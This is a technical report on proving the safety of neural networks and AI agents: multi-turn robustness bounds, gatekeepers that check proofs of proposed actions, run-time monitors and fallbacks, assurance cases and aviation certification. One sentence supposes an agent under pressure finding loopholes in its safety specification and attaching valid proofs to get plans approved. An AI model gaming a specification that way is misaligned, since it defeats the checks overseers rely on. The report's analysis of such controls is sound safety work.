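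The statistics remain valid when an attacker's next question depends on the model's last reply, as long as the testers fix the attacker's strategy in advance. In one version of the test, the attacker moves closer to the harmful goal after the model answers and backs off after it refuses. *Lumos* (2025) specifies a similar test with three turns and seven possible questions, which allows at most 210 sequences. None of these tests covers an attacker who invents a better strategy.

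*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) aims for a worst-case bound instead. At each turn, the attacker may choose any message within five character edits of a given one. If each turn stays safe with probability at least p, whatever has happened before, all k turns stay safe with probability at least p^k. For p = 0.95 and 20 turns, that is 0.36. An agent that takes 500 actions, each safe with probability 0.999, would get a bound of 0.61. The paper tries to improve on p^k by dividing conversations into clusters and bounding the risk within each cluster and the risk of each move between clusters. For the model LLaMA-2-7B, it reports a lower bound of 0.36 for five turns and 0.02 for 20.

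These figures are estimates, not proven bounds. The theorem requires the probability of staying safe for the worst message in the worst state, but the experiments estimate it from 100 samples per cluster, which can easily miss the worst case. The reported numbers also conflict with the formulas. The formula behind the main results multiplies a simpler cluster-based bound by a number no greater than 1 for each move between clusters, so its result can never exceed the simpler bound. Yet the paper reports 0.36 for the main formula and 0.34 for the simpler bound. Finally, a real attacker would rewrite the whole message rather than change five characters.

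### Moving the proof outside the network

All these guarantees concern short classifications, short replies or chosen families of conversations, which is a long way from covering an agent that acts for days. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proving something about the effects of an AI system's actions instead of about its internal workings. Their framework has three parts:

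- A world model describes mathematically how actions change the world.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

One way to apply the framework is to place a gatekeeper, a small and simple program, between the AI system and the world. The system may use any planning method, but it must submit a proof that its plan meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the plan if the check fails.

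For the antibiotic controller described earlier, a gatekeeper can check whether a proposed dose is safe, according to the model of the body, with one multiplication and one addition. The check uses the same arithmetic whether the proposal comes from a network with 192 ReLUs or a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters. It also covers every prompt and every turn, because no dose reaches the patient without passing it.

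### The gap between the model and the world

The gatekeeper's guarantee depends on how accurate its model of the patient is. In the earlier example, the model allowed a dose of up to 646 milligrams. If each milligram actually raises this patient's peak concentration by 0.02 milligrams per litre instead of 0.0155, the maximum dose brings the peak to 42.9 milligrams per litre, above the limit of 40, even though every step of the proof is correct.

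In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used Python testing library, centrally objects that a proof about a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent that effort identifying specific threats and asking directly why each would or wouldn't cause harm, but still wants formal methods as one part of a wider portfolio.

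Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to check its landing software. The check could rule out certain bugs in the code, but it proved nothing about the atmosphere, the parachute or a faulty transistor. Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI argue that the threats from AI that people worry about most are even harder to model than a landing, because they involve human bodies, minds and societies.

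The sharpest disagreement is about machines that make DNA. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that such machines should come with a proof that they can't produce dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that a sequence is safe for humans, which would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists are nowhere near able to simulate a person. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

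Defenders reply that they meant a biosafety board, not the machine, to decide which sequences are safe. The board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. This is a much easier specification, because comparing a sequence with a list requires no biology. But the board still has to judge each sequence, and the proof would hold even if the board permitted a dangerous one by mistake. The machine also couldn't make a harmless new sequence until the board had approved it, which could slow research.

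The reply works best where an AI system affects the world through a narrow channel and people can specify in advance what is allowed through it. Passwords, drug doses and DNA orders are plausible examples. Chatbot conversations don't fit, because someone can mislead people with a true statement or a genuine photograph taken out of context, and no list of permitted sentences would prevent that and leave the chatbot useful.

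A physical machine may also differ from the design assumed in the proof. Its owner would have to check that the factory had built it correctly and that nobody had altered it. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the model answering is the one the developer verified. Defenders propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, but the proof would then depend on a model of the possible physical attacks.

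Defenders also point out that every branch of engineering relies on simplified models. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that reliably lead to working chips without simulating every atom. But those rules come from long experience with similar chips, and nobody has comparable experience with the effects of a new and highly capable agent. Another argument is that powerful AI systems will find and exploit any flaw in an unverified system. If so, guarantees are badly needed, but an accurate world model is no easier to build.

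Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the weights of a language model with even a few billion parameters are far beyond what verifiers can usefully analyse. Defenders largely agree, so they put the check outside the network. Some would go further and restrict powerful AI to solving formally stated problems, with no freedom to pursue goals of its own. Hatfield-Dodds calls this unstable, because anyone could repeatedly ask such a tool for the best next action and carry it out. A gatekeeper prevents this only on the machines that have one, so the proposal also depends on who controls the computers and the equipment.

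### What cheap machine-written proofs change

A gatekeeper is practical only if AI systems can write proofs that a simple program can check. Until recently, that would have been a serious obstacle, since people needed years to write long proofs in this form. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose published proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom Math's staff, finished the work in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

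Similar teams of agents could fill many of the gaps in the proofs described earlier. Hellwig and colleagues checked by eye that one set lay inside another, and Sirman and colleagues' proof assumes that Marabou's result is correct. Agents could write the missing proofs, or prove that Marabou's code is sound. People would still have to trust the small program that checks each proof, but not the agents that wrote it.

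Agents may also find shorter proofs. Gross and colleagues made a proof about a small network four million times shorter, but only after people had reverse-engineered the network. If agents can reverse-engineer larger networks, broad guarantees will become practical to prove wherever a short proof exists.

However, they can't shorten a proof that is already as short as possible. If most complexity theorists are right, some true specifications of ReLU networks have only enormously long proofs, and the hardness result behind Agarwal's trilemma holds no matter who or what writes the proof. For such a specification, an engineer would have to accept a weaker guarantee or choose a different network.

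Machine-written proofs don't supply the specification either. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line: for n > 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. Mathematicians had agreed on that statement for centuries before anyone proved it. No comparable statement exists for "this agent does no harm". Agents can draft one, but a proof checker can only confirm that the theorem follows from its assumptions. A person still has to judge whether the theorem expresses the property its users want.

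That judgement matters more when the system that must meet the specification is also good at finding proofs. An agent under pressure to get its plans approved could find loopholes in the specification that are less obvious than never giving a dose, and attach a valid proof to each plan.

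## How are narrow and broad proofs combined to approve a product?

A regulator that approves an aircraft system must judge the whole product, including its sensors, its computer and the people who use it. No single proof covers all of that. Manufacturers therefore write an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a claim such as "this system is acceptably safe" into smaller claims and supports each with its own evidence. The evidence may be a proof, a set of tests or a feature of the design.

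*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case for a version of ACAS Xu that combines a neural network with part of the original lookup table. The case uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to the claims and evidence that support it. The table serves as the specification, so one claim is that the system always gives the table's advisory. A verifier can help prove that claim, but a complete case also needs evidence from elsewhere that the table's advisories prevent collisions and that the sensors are accurate.

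The US Federal Aviation Administration is exploring another way to organise the argument, called Overarching Properties. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies it to a system at the highest level of criticality, where a failure could be catastrophic. The manufacturer has to show that the specification captures what users need, that the product meets the specification, and that nothing else in the product causes unacceptable harm. Most of the proofs described so far help to show only that the product meets its specification.

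### Contracts between components

Engineers can combine narrow proofs into a broad argument by giving each component a contract, a set of assumptions and a guarantee that holds whenever they are true. For example, a car might use a camera network to estimate the distance to a stationary obstacle and a controller to apply the brakes.

| Component | Assumptions | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network | Daylight | Every estimate is within 2 metres of the true distance |
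| Brake controller | Estimates within 2 metres; speed at most 15 metres per second; brakes slow the car by at least 5 metres per second squared; first estimate at least 30 metres from the obstacle | The car stops before the obstacle |

The controller reads the estimate ten times a second and brakes fully once the estimate is 27 metres or less. At the last reading before braking, the estimate was above 27 metres, so the true distance was above 25. The car moves at most 1.5 metres between readings, so more than 23.5 metres remain when braking starts. Stopping takes 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres, so the car stops at least a metre short. This proof requires no analysis of images, and the evidence for the camera can be gathered separately, without modelling the brakes.

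Suppose someone drives the car at night and the camera overestimates distances by 4 metres. The brakes may then start only 21.5 metres from the obstacle, and the car hits it at about 3 metres per second. Neither component has broken its contract, because the camera's contract covers only daylight, but the conclusion about the car no longer follows. Wang and colleagues' proof about a camera-guided car had a similar weakness, because only a dataset supported its assumption about the network's ordinary error.

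If the guarantees hold only with some probability, adding their failure probabilities gives an upper limit on how often the combined argument fails. Suppose the camera fails to meet its guarantee on at most one drive in 10,000 and the brakes on at most one in 100,000. The argument then fails on at most 11 drives in 100,000, even if the two failures tend to occur together.

Contracts can also be circular. Suppose the camera's estimates are accurate only below 15 metres per second because of motion blur, and the controller keeps the car below that speed only if the estimates are accurate. A car travelling at 20 metres per second with wrong estimates satisfies both contracts. The argument works only if the car starts below 15 metres per second and each guarantee depends on conditions at an earlier moment. An accurate estimate at one step then keeps the speed low until the next, and the rest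 of the drive follows by induction.

The method is older than neural controllers. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015) describes how Rockwell Collins developed compositional techniques to verify models of a system's architecture that would otherwise be too large to analyze.

### Monitors and fallbacks

If an assumption might fail during use, the product can check it while running. In run-time assurance, a monitor checks for signs that the system is leaving the region where it is known to be safe, and switches control to a simpler, verified fallback. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which a neural network and a backup planner each proposed a manoeuvre. Separate software predicted the paths of both aircraft and selected a plan. The tests included a network that the engineers had deliberately made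 defective.

The switch from the network to the fallback needs its own proof. Suppose a drone must stay below 120 metres, and its network can make it climb at up to 5 metres per second. The fallback slows the climb at 2.5 metres per second squared and then hovers, so the drone needs 5 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the height once a second and switching takes another 0.2 seconds, the drone can climb 6 metres before the fallback starts. The altimeter may also read a metre too low. The monitor therefore has to switch at 108 metres, 12 metres below the limit. Switching at 115 metres, which allows only for the stopping distance, could let the drone reach 127 metres.

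The proof therefore has to cover every command the network could give before the fallback takes over, as well as errors and delays in the monitor. It must also show, usually using an invariant set, that the fallback is safe from every state in which it might start. Even hovering is safe only until the battery runs low. If the network and the monitor share an altimeter, a fault in it could cause the network to make an error that the monitor then misses. If control can return to the network, the proof must also cover repeated switching.

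Nobody then has to prove that the network respects the height limit, but the network can't freely use 12 metres of airspace, and the fallback may interrupt it too often. A monitor that detects unusual inputs, or one that tests a supermartingale certificate, can also miss a failure or detect it too late, so a claim that depends on such a monitor needs a bound on how often that happens.

Safety Nets, the design that Christensen and colleagues study, apply the same idea to errors that engineers find before deployment. The system stores the correct advisory for every input on which the network is known to be wrong. A check module searches these entries first and runs the network only if it finds no match. The study that introduced the design divided a simplified version of the ACAS Xu problem, with both aircraft speeds fixed, into 304,000 boxes. Bound propagation checked each box, and slower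 exact solvers handled those it left undecided. The network's advisory matched the table's about 95% of the time, and storing the correct advisories for the rest took at most 162 kilobytes.

Christensen and colleagues instead ran their networks for simplified horizontal and vertical systems on every point of a grid. Their best designs reproduced at least 97% of the data and, with the stored corrections, matched the table at every point. The horizontal system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original. But unlike a proof over a box, a check at grid points doesn't cover the inputs between them. To rely on the result, developers would have to make the deployed system round each input to a grid point, as Bak and Tran's modified ACAS Xu did.

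### Limits on where a product may be used

A manufacturer can also restrict the product to conditions for which it has evidence, which aviation engineers call the operational design domain. The car might be limited to daylight, dry roads and speeds of at most 15 metres per second. These limits become part of the approval, so someone has to enforce them. A speed limit is easy to check in use, but "no dirt on the lens" is much harder. Separate tests in rain and at night don't show how the camera performs on a rainy night, so combinations of conditions matter too.

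For networks with few inputs, proofs can help set the limits. In a talk published by MathWorks, the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace presents a method that divides the whole input space into regions at various resolutions. A verifier then tries to prove that the network's error stays below a set threshold in each region. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, suggest a related use for networks whose training data form clusters. A verifier proves that every point within some distance of a cluster's centre gets the same label, and the deployed system can use these regions as guards. A network with a known Lipschitz constant can instead compute a certificate for each input as it arrives.

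The approved domain may be too small to be useful. Bak and Tran's only proof of safety for ACAS Xu applies when the aircraft carrying the system flies at 680 miles per hour or more, and few unmanned aircraft fly that fast.

### A network that predicts when a bearing will wear out

In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a study of how formal methods could support the approval of neural networks. They tried the methods on a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground, so an error can't directly affect flight control, but an overestimate could leave a worn bearing in service.

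Collins also turned the problem into a benchmark for the yearly verification competition. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it has three networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. Their 400 to 800 inputs come from sensor readings taken at successive times. The specifications are of three kinds:

| Property | Region | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 2 to 16 inputs vary by 5–40% around one test point | The estimate stays close to its original value |
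| Monotonicity | Readings shift in one direction by 5–20% from one test point | The estimate moves in the expected direction |
| If-then | Stated ranges of inputs | The estimate falls within an expected range |

The stability regions are narrow even for local proofs. If 16 of 400 inputs can vary, the other 384 are fixed, so the region has no volume in the full input space. It also excludes the ordinary case where every sensor is slightly noisy.

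Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, started from requirements meant to hold for all inputs. To make them manageable, they replaced each with a set of local properties at the points of the test dataset. They then combined over-approximation, which can prove a local property, with simulations that search for counterexamples. They left it to future work to determine how much the replacement loses.

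Statistics can partly extend proofs about individual points to future inputs. Suppose the verifier proves stability around each of 1,000 independent test points drawn from the conditions of use. The zero-failure bound then shows, with 99.9% confidence, that stability fails around at most 0.7% of future inputs. The proofs cover every variation around each point, so sampling only has to account for which points occur in use. The bound requires independent readings, and 1,000 overlapping readings from ten bearings provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent ones.

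Accuracy still has to be tested on data from bearings with known lifetimes, since a network that always predicted 500 hours would be perfectly stable. EASA and Collins also assessed the quality of the data statistically. They concluded that verification tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs.

### What regulators and standards accept

EASA's guidance allows formal proof but doesn't require it. According to EASA, the ForMuLA project identified some formal methods as efficient ways to meet some of its certification objectives. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) note that EASA's guidance advocates using formal methods when manufacturers verify trained models. The ForMuLA study doesn't recommend any particular method or tool. EASA (2026) expects evidence, in proportion to the risk, that a system performs its intended function safely within its declared domain. This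 includes robustness testing and monitoring after deployment.

The guidance is still changing. EASA published the current issue of its AI concept paper in March 2024. In June 2026 it published a proposed successor that also covers reinforcement learning and advanced automation, and it took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It had also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on the specifications closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

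The main industry standard, SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324, is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two standards bodies that are writing it, had planned to publish it in June 2026. The target is now 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, and supporting reports are due in mid-2027. Cofer's outline of an earlier draft calls for evidence of three properties:

- generalisation, meaning good performance on inputs between the training examples
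- stability, meaning that small changes to an input don't cause large changes in the output
- robustness, which here means acceptable behaviour near the edge of the operating domain.

Formal proof is one way to provide this evidence. Cofer suggests that manufacturers could rule out unintended behaviour in simple networks, which have a few numerical inputs with known ranges, by using formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data. Cofer thought such networks could support even the most critical functions. Complex networks, such as those that process images, could not yet meet the objectives at that level. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have since shown that some learned systems, including one that classifies runway signs, are compatible with conventional processes up to level C, two levels below the most critical.

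The international ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in general, not just in aviation. Its first part, a 2021 technical report, only describes the available methods. The second, a 2023 standard, explains how to choose and apply formal methods but doesn't require anyone to use them for a given product. A draft on the verification and validation of AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2025) lists the first part as a related standard, alongside safety standards for cars, industrial equipment and railways that recommend formal verification for critical software.

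Regulators may also have to decide how far to trust AI systems that write proofs. EASA suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but that it should be qualified if people rely on the output without that check. On that principle, an agent that writes proofs for a small, trusted checker to verify would be easier to accept than one that only reports a verdict.

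### Do local proofs give false confidence?

A long list of local proofs can make a system look safer than it is. In *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, Lin and Logsdon (2026) caution that evidence about a model doesn't automatically extend to the full autonomous system. For example, Bak and Tran found collisions in ACAS Xu despite the earlier proofs about its networks.

But local analysis can also find hazards that good average performance hides. Cofer describes how engineers used Marabou to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but discovered that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. In another experiment, Teuber and colleagues found only through verification that a controller that performed very well on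 average was vulnerable to unlikely wind disturbances.

Someone who saw only the first Boeing result might have trusted the network too much, but the mistake would have been in the argument built on the proof. A good assurance case guards against this by linking each proof to a specific hazard and stating the proof's region and assumptions. Reviewers can then check which hazards the evidence doesn't address. For example, a proof that a few noisy readings can't greatly change a bearing's predicted lifetime rules out one cause of a bad maintenance decision at the tested points. Even many such proofs would not justify using the network on a type of bearing missing from the test data.
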